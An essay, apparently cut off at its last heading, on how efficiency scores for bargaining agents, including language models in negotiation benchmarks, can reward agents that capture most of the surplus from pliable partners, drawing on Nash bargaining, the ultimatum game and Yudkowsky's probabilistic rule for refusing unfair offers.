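# Surplus capture by agents that reach efficient outcomes with pliable partners

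## Surplus, Pareto improvements and the ultimatum game

Surplus capture occurs when one party to a bargain takes most of what the two parties gain by making a deal. It matters when measuring how cooperative an agent is, whether that agent is a person, a short program or a language model. One natural measure is the share of the available gain that the agent realises when it bargains. An agent whose partner prefers any deal to none can get a perfect score on this measure while keeping nearly all of the gain. Economists had the concepts to describe this problem long before language models were used in bargaining, and one small example introduces most of them.

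### Dividing a sum of 10

Two parties can share a sum of 10 if they agree on how to divide it, but each gets 0 if they don't. The amount each party gets without a deal is its *disagreement payoff*, here 0. The *surplus* is the total the two parties gain from a deal compared with no deal, here the whole 10. A party's *surplus share* is its fraction of the realised surplus, so if they settle on 9:1, the first party's share is 0.9 and the second's is 0.1.

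In practice, disagreement payoffs are rarely zero. Miceli-Barone, Belle and Cohen (2026), in *Used Car Salesbots?*, describe a buyer who can get a kilogram of rice on the open market for $2.00 and a seller who can sell it there for $1.00. Any price in between leaves both better off than trading elsewhere, and the total surplus is $1.00 at any of these prices. At $1.50 each gains 50 cents. At $1.10 the seller receives $1.10 but gains only 10 cents over selling on the open market, while the buyer gains 90 cents, which is the 9:1 split again. If p is the price, b the buyer's limit and s the seller's limit, the buyer's share of the surplus is (b − p)/(b − s) and the seller's is (p − s)/(b − s). *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) scores trading agents with these formulas.

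A *Pareto improvement*, named after the economist Vilfredo Pareto, is a change that makes at least one party better off and none worse off. Moving from no deal to 5:5 is a Pareto improvement, and so is moving from no deal to 9:1, because the first party goes from 0 to 9 and the second from 0 to 1. An outcome is *Pareto-efficient* when no further Pareto improvement is possible. Both 5:5 and 9:1 are Pareto-efficient, because from either split the only way to give one party more is to take it from the other. Moving from 9:1 to 5:5 is not a Pareto improvement, because the first party loses 4, even though the second gains 4.

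CORE Econ's *Evaluating outcomes*, a section of an online economics textbook, describes the Pareto criterion as cautious. Even a very unequal distribution of food is Pareto-efficient if people who enjoy it at least a little eat all of it, since feeding the starving would take food from someone else. An efficient outcome is also not always a Pareto improvement on a wasteful one. If the two parties settle on 4:4 and waste the remaining 2, the deal is inefficient because sharing the lost 2 would help both. A 9:1 split wastes nothing, but it is not a Pareto improvement on 4:4 because the second party would drop from 4 to 1, so the criterion does not rank the two outcomes.

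An *efficiency score* does rank them. It is the share of the available surplus realised in an agent's games, whoever receives it. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a negotiation benchmark for language models, computes efficiency for a single deal as the total gain divided by the largest possible total gain. By that measure 9:1 scores 10/10 and the wasteful 4:4 scores 8/10, although the second party gets four times as much from the 4:4 deal. Adding up gains also requires assuming that both parties' gains are on the same scale, which the Pareto criterion does not require. Throughout, payoffs are comparable sums of money, and a unit counts the same whoever gets it.

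### Why efficiency appeals as a measure

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (2020) describes problems of cooperation as those in which agents seek ways to jointly improve their welfare. An efficiency score measures how much of the possible joint improvement the agents achieved.

Researchers who train several learning systems together often ask whether the systems settle into a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no party could do better by changing its own strategy alone. But another outcome can be better for everyone. In an example from CORE Econ, two farmers each choose between a pesticide and integrated pest control. If neither sprays, each gets 3; if both spray, each gets 2; if only one sprays, the sprayer gets 4 and the other 1. Each farmer does better by spraying whatever the other does, so both spray and get 2 when they could have had 3. In place of the older equilibrium test, Baumann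 (2022) proposes in *Cooperative Artificial Intelligence* that learners should reach a Pareto-optimal (or Pareto-efficient) outcome, provided that at least one such outcome is an equilibrium. The farmers' game has no such outcome when played once, so the proposal doesn't apply to it. *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate* (2024) similarly defines successful cooperation in terms of Pareto-optimal Nash equilibria.

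Baumann acknowledges that this is a weak notion of cooperation, since it requires only that the agents miss no "easy wins". Much of its appeal comes from this weakness, because it doesn't depend on a particular view of fairness. Different people may build their agents around different ideas of a fair division, a clash that Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021) call normative disagreement in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*. Agents that follow one of those ideas would score lower on a test that presupposed another. But we can tell that a 4:4 split with 2 wasted could have gone better for both agents without settling what is fair.

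Testing for efficiency also reveals missed deals, which are easy to overlook once the parties have agreed. In *The Bargaining Problem*, Nash (1950) imagined two people, Bill and Jack, who can barter but have no money, and listed how much each of them values each item they own. If Bill swaps a book for Jack's pen, Bill gains 8 and Jack gains 3. If Bill instead trades the book, a whip, a ball and a bat for Jack's pen, toy and knife, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. The simple swap is a Pareto improvement on no deal, but it is inefficient because the larger trade makes both of them better off still.

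Language models leave a substantial share of the joint value unclaimed when they negotiate. In the negotiations that *Mind or Message?* (2026) analyses, 160 pairs of agents reached agreement 96.2% of the time, but only 0.7% of the agreements were Pareto-optimal and the average deal lost 20.5% of the available joint value. In 76.6% of deals, the agents missed the best option on an issue where their interests were compatible. Judged only by how often they reached a deal, these agents would look like excellent negotiators. People also miss value, though less of it. Zhu and colleagues had 23 pairs of business-school students negotiate a job offer, and the average pair realised 87.4% of the largest possible joint gain.

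All of this requires the parties to have several things to trade. When they bargain only over a price, any deal realises the whole surplus and the price determines only how it is divided, as Miceli-Barone and colleagues point out. An agent's average efficiency across games then depends only on how often it closes a deal, at least when the sums at stake are equal. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* uses the deal rate as a measure of efficiency. When the parties divide a fixed 10, an efficiency score therefore shows only whether they agreed.

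### Choosing among efficient splits

Economists can distinguish a 9:1 split from a 5:5 split with a *bargaining solution*, a rule that picks one outcome from those available. Nash's is the best known. He asked what two highly rational parties with equal bargaining skill would accept as a fair bargain. He assumed that they leave no mutual gain unclaimed, that a symmetric situation has a symmetric outcome, that the outcome does not depend on the units in which each party measures its gains, and that removing options they would not have chosen does not change the outcome. The only rule that meets these conditions is to choose the outcome with the largest product of the two parties' gains over their disagreement payoffs.

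This *Nash product* is 9 × 1 = 9 for a 9:1 split and 5 × 5 = 25 for a 5:5 split. If the first party gets x, the product is x(10 − x) = 25 − (x − 5)², so it is largest at the equal split and falls with the square of the distance from it.

| Outcome | Total gain | Nash product | Smaller of the two gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| No deal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 4:4, with 2 wasted | 8 | 16 | 4 |
| 10:0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
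| 9:1 | 10 | 9 | 1 |
| 7:3 | 10 | 21 | 3 |
| 5:5 | 10 | 25 | 5 |

Every split that uses up the whole sum has the same total, but the Nash products can differ. Grading all outcomes by this product, rather than using it only to find the best one, ranks the wasteful 4:4 above the efficient 9:1. The product can also be higher for a deal with a smaller total. If Bill keeps the ball in the barter example, the gains become 14 and 4, which add up to 18 instead of 17. Both deals are Pareto-efficient, but the product is 56 if Bill keeps the ball and 60 if he gives it up, so he gives it up under Nash's rule.

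Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, started from different assumptions and derived a solution that divides the gains in proportion to the most each party could get. With a plain sum of 10, each party could get up to 10, so the split is again 5:5. Now suppose a regulation stops the second party from receiving more than 5. Nash's solution stays at 5:5, because the cap rules out only other splits. The Kalai-Smorodinsky solution moves to about 6.7:3.3, because the first party could still get 10 and the second only 5. Each party can now cite an established theory for the split it prefers. Baumann uses these two solutions to illustrate how cooperation can fail because of different notions of fairness, even when everyone can see everyone's payoffs.

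A reasonable party cannot call just any outcome fair. Stastny and colleagues consider a game with two Pareto-efficient equilibria, one paying 15 and 10, the other paying 1 and 11. They judge the second to be uncooperative. No impartial rule could favour it, because if the two parties swapped places in the first outcome, they would get 10 and 15, which is more for each of them than 1 and 11.

That argument doesn't rule out the 9:1 split. Swapping places in 5:5 gives 5:5 again, and the first party prefers 9 to 5. Calling 9:1 uncooperative therefore requires a view about distribution, and efficiency was attractive because it avoided such views.

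### One offer and one answer

In the *ultimatum game*, a proposer offers a split of a sum, and a responder accepts or rejects it. If the responder accepts, each party gets what the proposer suggested; if the responder rejects, both get nothing. There is no counter-offer or second round. Güth and Kocher (2013) observe in *More than Thirty Years of Ultimatum Bargaining Experiments* that only a rejection can cause inefficiency, because the size of the sum is constant. Güth and two students ran the first experiment on the game and published it in 1982.

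The textbook prediction assumes that each party cares only about its own money and knows that the other does too. The prediction follows from working backwards from the last move. Suppose the parties are dividing 10 in whole units. A responder offered 1 gets 1 by accepting and 0 by rejecting, so the responder accepts, and would also accept any larger offer. The proposer foresees this, offers 1 and keeps 9.

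A responder offered $0 gets nothing whether they accept or reject. EconPort's *Ultimatum Game*, a page in an online handbook of experimental economics, handles this case with a tie-breaking rule under which an indifferent responder accepts, so the proposer keeps the whole $10. Without that rule, the proposer offers the smallest positive amount, $1.

The prediction depends on backward reasoning, because every division of the sum can be a Nash equilibrium, as Güth and Kocher show. Suppose the responder's rule is to reject anything below 5. The proposer's best reply is to offer 5, and the responder then gains nothing by changing the rule. Game theorists exclude this equilibrium by requiring *subgame perfection*, which means that a strategy must be a best reply at every point the game could reach, even those it never does. A self-interested responder would accept an actual offer of 1, so on this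 view the threat to refuse it is not credible. Real responders refuse low offers often enough to make such offers a poor choice for the proposer, but researchers still compare responders' behaviour with the prediction.

CORE Econ's *The ultimatum game* describes the predicted outcome as Pareto-efficient, although unfair. The whole sum is paid out, so neither agent would lose points on an efficiency score. Yet it is hard to call either agent cooperative. The proposer offers 1 and keeps 9, and would do the same with any partner who accepted it. The responder accepts any offer above zero, so the proposer never loses a deal by demanding too much.

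## How an efficiency score ranks three kinds of agent

Suppose agents divide a sum of 10 in whole units, and each agent proposes in half of its games and responds in the other half. An *extracting agent* offers 1 and accepts any offer of 1 or more. A *yielding agent* offers 5 and also accepts any offer of 1 or more. A *resisting agent* offers 5 and rejects any offer below 5.

An agent's *acceptance policy* is its rule for accepting offers. Extracting and yielding agents are both *pliable partners*, meaning that they accept any deal that is better for them than no deal. Since they have the same acceptance policy, they differ only in what they propose. Yielding and resisting agents propose the same split, but their acceptance policies differ. That is the only difference between them.

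### The six pairings

When an extracting agent meets a yielding agent, it keeps 9 when it proposes and gets 5 when it responds, averaging 7. The yielding agent gets the remaining 1 and 5, averaging 3. Every game ends in a deal, so both score 100% for efficiency.

When an extracting agent meets a resisting agent, half of the games fail because the extracting agent offers 1 and the resisting agent turns it down. In the other half, the resisting agent offers 5 and the extracting agent accepts. Both agents average 2.5 and score 50%.

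| Pairing | Average payoffs | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Extracting and extracting | 5 and 5 | 100% |
| Extracting and yielding | 7 and 3 | 100% |
| Extracting and resisting | 2.5 and 2.5 | 50% |
| Yielding and yielding | 5 and 5 | 100% |
| Yielding and resisting | 5 and 5 | 100% |
| Resisting and resisting | 5 and 5 | 100% |

Only one pairing wastes anything. Both of its agents lose the same number of points, so the score doesn't distinguish the agent that demanded 9 from the one that turned down 1.

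### How the ranking depends on the partners

The *partner panel* is the set of partners an agent plays against in a test. If the panel contains only yielding agents, all three kinds of agent score 100%, although the extracting agent keeps 9 out of 10 whenever it proposes. If extracting agents replace half of the panel, the extracting and yielding agents still score 100%, but the resisting agent scores 75%. It receives offers in half of its games, and half of those offers come from extracting agents. It refuses the extracting agents' offers, so it loses a quarter of its games.

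Let e be the fraction of extracting partners on the panel and q the fraction of resisting partners, with yielding partners making up the rest. The extracting agent loses a game only when it proposes to a resisting partner, so its score is 1 − q/2. The resisting agent loses a game only when an extracting partner proposes to it, so its score is 1 − e/2. The yielding agent never loses a game, so it always scores 1. The extracting agent has a higher efficiency score than the resisting agent whenever e is greater than q.

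The average payoffs, calculated from the pairings in the same way, are 7 − 2e − 4.5q for the extracting agent, 5 − 2e for the yielding agent and 5 − 2.5e for the resisting agent. Each cell below gives an agent's efficiency score followed by its average payoff.

| Panel | Extracting agent | Yielding agent | Resisting agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| All yielding | 100%, 7 | 100%, 5 | 100%, 5 |
| Half extracting, half yielding | 100%, 6 | 100%, 4 | 75%, 3.75 |
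| A third of each | 83%, 4.83 | 100%, 4.33 | 83%, 4.17 |
| Half resisting, half yielding | 75%, 4.75 | 100%, 5 | 100%, 5 |
| All resisting | 50%, 2.5 | 100%, 5 | 100%, 5 |

If all the agents on a panel play one another, the average efficiency is 1 − eq. It is perfect when the panel has either no extracting agents or no resisting agents. A developer could therefore remove all the waste by training agents either to stop making greedy offers or to stop refusing them.

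The same bias towards acceptance appears with any agents whose behaviour is fixed. An agent's score is half the probability that its partners accept its offers plus half the probability that it accepts theirs. Accepting more offers cannot lower the second term. The first term reaches its maximum once every partner accepts, so a more generous offer adds nothing, and on a panel of pliable partners an offer of 1 is enough to reach that maximum.

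Other ways of judging an agent also depend on its partners. In *Empirical Game Theoretic Analysis*, a survey of methods for analysing games through simulation, Wellman, Tuyls and Greenwald (2024) point out that one player's strategy generally can't be evaluated without assumptions about the other players. One option they describe is to assume the worst about those players. In the example, the worst efficiency score is 50% for the extracting and resisting agents and 100% for the yielding agent.

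A tester could instead assume that everyone else plays a Nash equilibrium and measure an agent's regret, which is how much more it could have earned with its best reply. Two extracting agents are in equilibrium, and so are two resisting agents. The extracting agent has a regret of 0 against extracting partners and 2.5 against resisting partners, and the resisting agent has the reverse. Assuming rational partners therefore does not settle the ranking either, because the tester still has to choose an equilibrium.

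Rankings also shift in practice when the partners change. Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia*, report a contest in which 25 teams submitted language-model agents. The agents first played with partners that the organisers had built from common patterns of human behaviour, including naive altruism, stubbornness and conditional cooperation. The five leading agents and a baseline agent then played one another. The agent that had ranked first came last of the six on Elo, a rating system borrowed from chess, and the agent that had ranked fourth came first. Some of this may be noise, since the leaders' first-round Elo gaps were small, and three voting-based methods put the earlier leader fourth instead of last. But the agent that did best with the organisers' partners was clearly not the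 best with the other finalists.

### Fixed partners and partners that adapt

So far, an extracting partner has kept offering 1 no matter how often the resisting agent refused. If proposers instead learn each responder's acceptance policy and offer the least it accepts, they offer 5 to resisting responders and 1 to extracting and yielding ones. Every game then ends in a deal and every agent scores 100%, even though resisting responders get more than yielding ones.

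Fixed partners never change their offers, so a panel of them shows what an agent loses by refusing but not what it could gain. On any such panel the resisting agent earns 5 − 2.5e, which is never more than the yielding agent's 5 − 2e. Scoring agents by their own earnings would therefore also favour yielding over resisting. When proposers can adapt, a responder that refuses loses 1 if the proposer never changes its offer and gains 4 if the proposer does. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) notes more generally that rational agents will exploit a partner that cooperates unconditionally. An agent that is robust to exploitation stops cooperating when it has evidence that its partner is uncooperative.

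Fixed partners can also determine the result before the tested agent acts. *Cooperation Without Adaptation* (2026) uses a game in which six players contribute towards a shared target and risk a loss if they miss it. In one design, a language model plays with five scripted partners. Whatever the model does, the group reaches the target if the partners always contribute 4 and misses it if they always contribute 0. Success with the generous partners is therefore no evidence about the model, much as a perfect efficiency score with yielding partners is no evidence of what an agent demands. Partners who contribute exactly their fair share make a better test, because the model's best choice then depends on the level of risk.

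*Self-play*, in which an agent plays copies of itself or partners trained jointly with it, is even less informative here. All three agents score 100% and average a payoff of 5. Two extracting agents split every game 9:1, but they take turns receiving the 9, so they average the same payoff as two agents that always split equally.

*Cross-play* pairs an agent with independently built partners, and it can reveal failures that don't appear in self-play. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) describes such a failure in the prisoner's dilemma, which has the same structure as the farmers' choice about spraying. The larger language models cooperated every time with copies of themselves. When paired with a smaller model that defected, they defected in reply, and every such pairing ended in mutual defection.

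Luo, Schoepflin and Wang (2026), in *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time*, measure separately how well a policy does with a given partner and how well it does against a partner that plays the best response to it. They study pricing algorithms, whose cooperation harms consumers, but they introduce the distinction with a repeated prisoner's dilemma between a policy that always cooperates and *tit-for-tat*, which copies its partner's previous move. Trained together, the two cooperate and both do well. A partner that always defects can then exploit the first policy, whereas the best response to tit-for-tat is to cooperate.

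The bargaining example has the same structure. A best-responding partner offers the yielding agent 1, and the partner averages 7 while the agent averages 3. The same partner offers the resisting agent 5, and both average 5. In the experiments with learning algorithms, Luo and colleagues found that one family of policies colluded with its training partners, but that a best-responding opponent could often exploit it.

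### Does greed lower the score?

A defender of efficiency scores can point out that greed lowers efficiency when partners resist. The extracting agent's score of 1 − q/2 falls to 50% when every agent on the panel resists. Similarly, in *E-Commerce Bench* (2026), a test in which language-model agents run a business and bargain with suppliers, the agents that capture the most surplus per deal are also the ones that occasionally hold out until the negotiation collapses.

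This defence works only if the tester includes enough resisting partners, and even then the lower efficiency score may not discourage extraction. In the example, the extracting agent earns more than the yielding agent as long as q is below 4/9, even though just below that level its efficiency score is about 78% and the yielding agent's is 100%.

*MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026) reports a starker case, with the model GPT-5.1 as the buyer. Using one hard-bargaining method, the buyer closed only 50.4% of deals but earned an average of 25.1 per attempt, counting failures as 0. Using another method, it closed 99.6% of deals but earned 22.5, because it paid much higher prices. Using the paper's own method, it closed 99.1% of deals and earned 30.7, more than with either of the others. A buyer can evidently get better prices without losing many deals.

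An extracting agent that adapts to its partners can avoid losing any deals. If it offers 5 to resisting partners and 1 to everyone else, it scores 100% on every panel and still takes 9 from each pliable partner. The score then falls only for greedy agents that misjudge their partners.

The defence is stronger when it concerns the resisting agent, because some refusals are failures of cooperation. An agent judges offers against a *fair reference point*, the division it treats as fair, and two reasonable agents can have different ones. In the earlier case, a regulation stops the second party from receiving more than 5. A proposer that follows the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution offers about 3.3, but a responder that follows Nash's solution insists on 5 and refuses. Both end up with nothing, although neither is trying to exploit the other.

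Stastny and colleagues observed this kind of breakdown in learning agents. In bargaining games with asymmetric payoffs, independently trained agents did slightly worse than jointly trained ones when they shared a standard of fairness, and much worse when their standards differed. Agents that could switch between standards reached agreement more often. But an agent that accepts either of two standards ends up following its partner's if the partner accepts only one, so this flexibility also makes it easier to exploit. An efficiency score reflects the additional agreements but not the greater vulnerability to exploitation.

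### Was efficiency meant to measure division?

Another defence of the efficiency score is that it was never meant to measure who gets what. Zhu and colleagues define the total gain from a negotiation without regard to how it is divided, and report each party's share separately. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* limits the field to improving joint welfare, which it describes as a relatively well-defined problem for any given situation and set of agents. It treats coercion as a possible downside of cooperative skills that should be studied alongside them.

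In some games, a tester needs to measure only efficiency. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) explains that when all agents receive the same payoff, Pareto efficiency and the highest total welfare coincide. There is nothing to divide, so the objective is unambiguous, and the remaining difficulty is getting the agents to settle on the same best outcome. Bargaining is different because the agents' interests conflict over which efficient outcome to choose.

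The defence is sound if the efficiency score is reported with a measure of division, but not if the score alone is used to rank agents by cooperativeness or to train them. A 9:1 deal and a 5:5 deal get the same score, but an agent that refuses 9:1 scores lower than one that accepts it. Training an agent on the score therefore encourages it to accept bad offers without encouraging it to make fairer ones.

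A fairness score alone would be a poor replacement for the efficiency score. *Sequential LLM Release Facilitates Manipulation in Regulated Markets* (2026) scores the two separately. In its price negotiations, the fairness score falls with the square of the distance between the agreed price and the price that splits the surplus equally, and a negotiation without a trade counts as perfectly fair. An agent that refused every deal would thus get a perfect fairness score and an efficiency score of zero. The extracting agent would also get a perfect fairness score with a panel of resisting partners, because they would refuse all of its lopsided offers and it would accept all of their equal ones.

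### An efficient outcome that no impartial rule favours

To show that an efficient outcome can be uncooperative, Stastny and colleagues use a lopsided version of *Bach or Stravinsky*, a game in which two people want to attend the same concert but prefer different ones. The choice between payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11) in their game separates two meanings of efficiency. Moving from (1, 11) to (15, 10) would give the first player 14 more and the second player 1 less, so it is not a Pareto improvement.

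A *welfare function* scores an outcome by combining everyone's payoffs into one number. No impartial welfare function that respects Pareto efficiency gives (1, 11) the higher score. Its total is 12 instead of 25, its smaller payoff is 1 instead of 10, and its Nash product is 11 instead of 150 when the payoff from failing to coordinate is set to 0.

A test for Pareto efficiency alone would pass (1, 11). An efficiency score based on the total would give it 12/25, or 48%, and so would catch the problem, but only because the second player's preferred outcome destroys so much value. In the ultimatum game, a greedy proposer takes value from the responder without destroying any, so the total stays at 10 and the score would miss the problem.

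The scoring method in Stastny and colleagues' experiments has the same gap when applied to a fixed sum. They compare an outcome with the best available one under each of several welfare functions and keep the highest result, so that agents with different reasonable standards can all score well. If total payoff is one of those functions, a 9:1 split gets the maximum score.

A measure that focuses on the partner's payoff can also miss extraction. Loftin, Bandyopadhyay and Çelikok (2024), in *On the Complexity of Learning to Cooperate with Populations*, define an agent's *altruistic regret* as the amount by which its partner's payoff falls short of a benchmark. The benchmark is the partner's payoff in whichever Pareto-optimal equilibrium is worst for that partner. *Social Cooperation in Conversational AI Agents* (2025) adopts the same measure. In the concert game, a second player who insists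 on (1, 11) leaves the first player with 1, which equals the benchmark, so the second player's altruistic regret is 0.

Loftin and colleagues expect that in practical cooperation tasks, outcomes that are good for the partner will usually be good for the agent too. That does not hold when the parties divide a fixed sum, because any gain for the partner is a loss for the agent. The benchmark is also too low to be useful there. Every division of the 10 can be an equilibrium, even one that leaves a party with nothing, so the benchmark is 0 for both the proposer and the responder. No agent can leave its partner with less than 0, so the extracting, yielding and resisting agents all pass.

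## The theory of refusing a profitable offer

A responder that refuses an offer of 1 out of 10 leaves both sides with nothing. But a policy of refusing such offers can benefit the responder, because a proposer that foresees the refusal offers 5 instead, and the responder never has to refuse.

An agent's *exploitability* is how far its payoff falls below its fair reference point when its partner knows its policy and responds in its own interest. If 5 is fair, a responder that accepts every offer has an exploitability of 4, while one that always rejects offers below 5 has an exploitability of 0.

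### How many proposers have to adapt

Some proposers don't know the responder's policy, or wouldn't change their offers if they did. Suppose a fraction a of proposers adapt to the policy and the rest always offer s, the smallest amount anyone offers. A responder that accepts everything gets s from all of them. A responder with a firm threshold of f gets f from the proposers that adapt and nothing from the others, so it averages a × f. The responder with the threshold therefore earns more when a is greater than s/f. If s is 1 and f is 5, over 20% of proposers must adapt.

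A responder gives up more by refusing stubborn proposers when they offer more. Suppose they always offer 4, while proposers that adapt still offer 1 to anyone who will take it. Accepting everything then earns a + 4(1 − a), and a threshold of 5 earns more only if over half of the proposers adapt.

Proposers can adapt by reading the responder's program, looking up its record or learning from their own failed offers. It takes experiments to find out how much human proposers do this.

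This calculation doesn't explain why the threshold should be 5. A responder that refused anything below 9 would earn 9 from every proposer that gave in, which makes it as greedy as the extracting agent. A theory of refusal therefore has to explain why a responder should stop at the fair amount and why a proposer shouldn't give in to one that demands more.

### Yudkowsky's rule for unfair bargains

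*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013), proposes a rule for doing both. His example is a prisoner's dilemma that two agents play for four rounds after reading each other's source code. In each round, each agent gets 3 if both cooperate and 2 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. The four-round totals are (12, 12) for mutual cooperation and (8, 8) for mutual defection.

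Suppose the first agent discovers that the second will cooperate in three rounds and defect in one, as long as the first cooperates in all four. The payoffs are then (9, 14), which is Pareto-efficient and gives the first agent 1 more than mutual defection. Yudkowsky considers it obvious that a rational agent should refuse. If the agent were willing to accept, anyone who knew its code would offer this bargain instead of the fair (12, 12).

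But firm refusal also blocks deals between agents that sincerely disagree. Suppose the second agent thinks (11, 13) is the fair outcome and finds (12, 12) as unfair as the first agent finds (9, 14). If each insists on the outcome it thinks is fair, they end up with (8, 8).

In Yudkowsky's solution, an agent may accept less than it considers fair for itself, but only if the other agent also gets less than the first considers fair for it. The first agent can't accept (11, 13), because the second would get more than 12 and so profit from its skewed idea of fairness. It can accept (10, 11), because the second would have got 12 by agreeing to the first agent's terms. The second agent can also accept (10, 11), because the first would have got 11 by agreeing to the second agent's terms. Each agent thinks the other has lost out by being stubborn, and both do better than they would without cooperating.

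Each agent could prepare a descending list of acceptable outcomes, such as (100, 100), (98, 99) and (96, 98). Each step lowers the agent's own payoff and lowers its partner's at least a little. The partner prepares a list from its own starting point, and they settle where the lists meet. If their ideas of fairness are too far apart, they don't cooperate. An agent that claims a larger share than its partner considers fair can only lower its own payoff, so demanding 9 out of 10 gains it nothing from a partner that follows the rule.

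An agent would get a lower efficiency score for following this rule. Together, the two can gain at most 8 over their no-cooperation payoffs of 8 each. They gain 5 under the compromise, a score of 62.5%, and 7 under the lopsided bargain, a score of 87.5%.

The rule assumes that each agent already has a fair reference point. Yudkowsky calls this part of the solution "magical", because there is no standard way to put two agents' payoffs on the same scale. The penalty must also leave the partner worse off once its other opportunities are counted. For example, a seller that objects to a low price might sell only half as many paperclips at that price, but this does not penalise a buyer who can get the other half from another seller on the same terms.

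### Armstrong's less wasteful alternative

In the comments on the post, Stuart Armstrong suggested that each agent should receive what the other considers its fair share. In the example, the second agent thinks 11 is fair for the first, and the first thinks 12 is fair for the second, so the payoffs are (11, 12), which is better for both than (10, 11). Neither can gain by exaggerating what it deserves, since an agent's idea of fairness now affects only its partner's payoff.

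Another commenter objected that this leaves neither agent with any reason to be fair to the other. The second agent could announce that a fair division leaves the first with only 9, and still get its own 12. The commenter calls agents "pirates" if they choose the outcome that is worst for their partner whenever they are otherwise indifferent. A pirate would make that announcement, and an agent that wanted to make threats could do so without losing anything. Under Yudkowsky's rule, an agent loses something with each step away from its partner's idea of fairness, and even a tiny loss is enough to deter a pirate.

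Commenters also pointed out that Armstrong's proposal is a special case of Yudkowsky's, with the penalty set to zero. Two agents that trust each other's reasoning can make the penalty very small and waste almost nothing. The penalty matters more when agents might make errors or bear ill will.

### Accepting unfair offers some of the time

A responder in the ultimatum game can only accept or refuse, so it can't negotiate a compromise like (10, 11), but it can accept some of the time. One commenter on the 2013 post proposed accepting the (11, 13) bargain with 80% probability. The second agent would then expect 0.8 × 13 + 0.2 × 8 = 12, the same as it would get from (12, 12). The first agent would expect 10.4, well above the 8 it would get by always refusing.

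At a probability of exactly 80%, the second agent expects the same payoff from the fair bargain and from its own demand. If the probability is slightly lower, it expects less from the demand. Yudkowsky later used this version of the rule in a novel, and *Probabilistic Negotiation* restates it for a sum of 10.

Let f be the proposer's fair payoff and x the larger amount it would keep under an unfair offer. If the responder accepts with probability p, the proposer expects p × x, which is less than f whenever p is less than f/x. The responder should therefore accept with a probability just under f/x. A higher probability would make the unfair offer profitable, and a much lower one would destroy more value than needed to deter a proposer that knows the policy.

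If the proposer keeps 6 and offers 4, the responder accepts with a probability just under 5/6, or 83%. The proposer expects slightly less than 5 and the responder about 3.33. If the proposer keeps 9, the probability is just under 5/9, or 56%. The proposer again expects slightly less than 5, but the responder expects only 0.56. Yudkowsky sets the probability a little further below f/x for worse offers, so that a greedier proposer always expects less.

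This softer policy lowers the break-even point, because the responder still earns something from stubborn proposers. If stubborn proposers always offer 1, the responder averages 5a + (1 − a) × 5/9, which exceeds the payoff of 1 from accepting everything when a is greater than 10%.

The table gives the break-even points for other fixed offers, assuming that adaptive proposers offer 1 to a responder that accepts everything and 5 to each of the other two.

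| Split by stubborn proposers | Probability of accepting (just under) | Break-even, firm threshold | Break-even, probabilistic rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6:4 | 83% | 50% | 14% |
| 7:3 | 71% | 43% | 18% |
| 8:2 | 63% | 33% | 16% |
| 9:1 | 56% | 20% | 10% |

The softer, probabilistic policy also raises the resisting agent's efficiency score. On the panel that was half extracting and half yielding, the firm version scored 75%, and the softer version would score about 89%, still below the yielding agent's 100%.

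The rule has no advantage over a firm threshold when the proposer adapts, because both policies lead to an offer of 5. One commenter on *Probabilistic Negotiation* makes this point and adds that an over-optimistic proposer might make a low offer, hoping to get lucky. The rule helps when the proposer has made a mistake, disagrees about what is fair or can't change its offer. Yudkowsky stresses that the aim isn't retaliation, since an unfair offer could be an honest mistake.

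Another commenter asked why a responder shouldn't publish greedier odds, such as accepting with a probability equal to the square of its share. The proposer would then do best to offer two thirds of the sum, which the responder would accept 4/9 of the time, for an average of 2.96. That is less than the 5 it gets by asking for half. Refusing everything below 9 would earn the responder more from a proposer that gave in. But the proposer can apply the same rule in reverse, offering 9 with a probability just under 5/9 and otherwise offering 5, which such a responder refuses. The responder then expects less than the 5 it would have got by asking for half.

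All of this depends on the proposer believing the published odds. *Probabilistic Negotiation* includes an example from its author's job. Before a performance review, the author told their employer that they would stay with 100% probability after a top rating, 90% after an average one, 70% after a below-average one and 50% if put on an improvement plan. The author got an average rating, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die, and stayed. The employer never saw the roll, although the author had offered a way to make the random draw verifiable. Without such a check, a responder could announce that it will accept 9:1 only 56% of the time and then always accept, since 1 is better than nothing once the offer has been made.

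### Proposers that return with a better offer

The ultimatum game allows only one offer, but negotiators can usually make another. Suppose a proposer opens with 9:1 and follows a refusal with 5:5. If the responder judges each offer separately, it accepts 9:1 with probability 5/9 and otherwise accepts 5:5. The proposer averages about 7.2 and the responder about 2.8.

A patient proposer can do even better by improving its offer one unit at a time, from 9:1 to 8:2 and so on down to 5:5. The responder accepts these offers with probabilities 5/9, 5/8, 5/7, 5/6 and 1. The proposer averages 8.33 and the responder 1.67. Every negotiation ends in a deal, so both get an efficiency score of 100%, but the responder's exploitability rises from 0 to about 3.3.

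To prevent this, the responder must keep the proposer's expected payoff from the whole negotiation at or below 5. If it accepts 9:1 a third of the time, the proposer expects 3 from that first offer, so the responder can accept a later equal offer at most 60% of the time. If it accepts 9:1 with probability 5/9, it must refuse everything afterwards, including a fair offer. Alternatively, it can refuse all unfair offers until the proposer has clearly made its final offer, and use the probabilistic rule only then.

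Both approaches can lead to the loss of good deals. A buyer might raise an offer because it has learned that the goods are worth more than it thought, or because its alternative fell through. A responder that never reconsiders would miss those deals, but always reconsidering gives proposers a reason to start low. The responder often can't tell whether a better offer reflects new information or a bargaining tactic.

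### Unknown payoffs and honest disagreement

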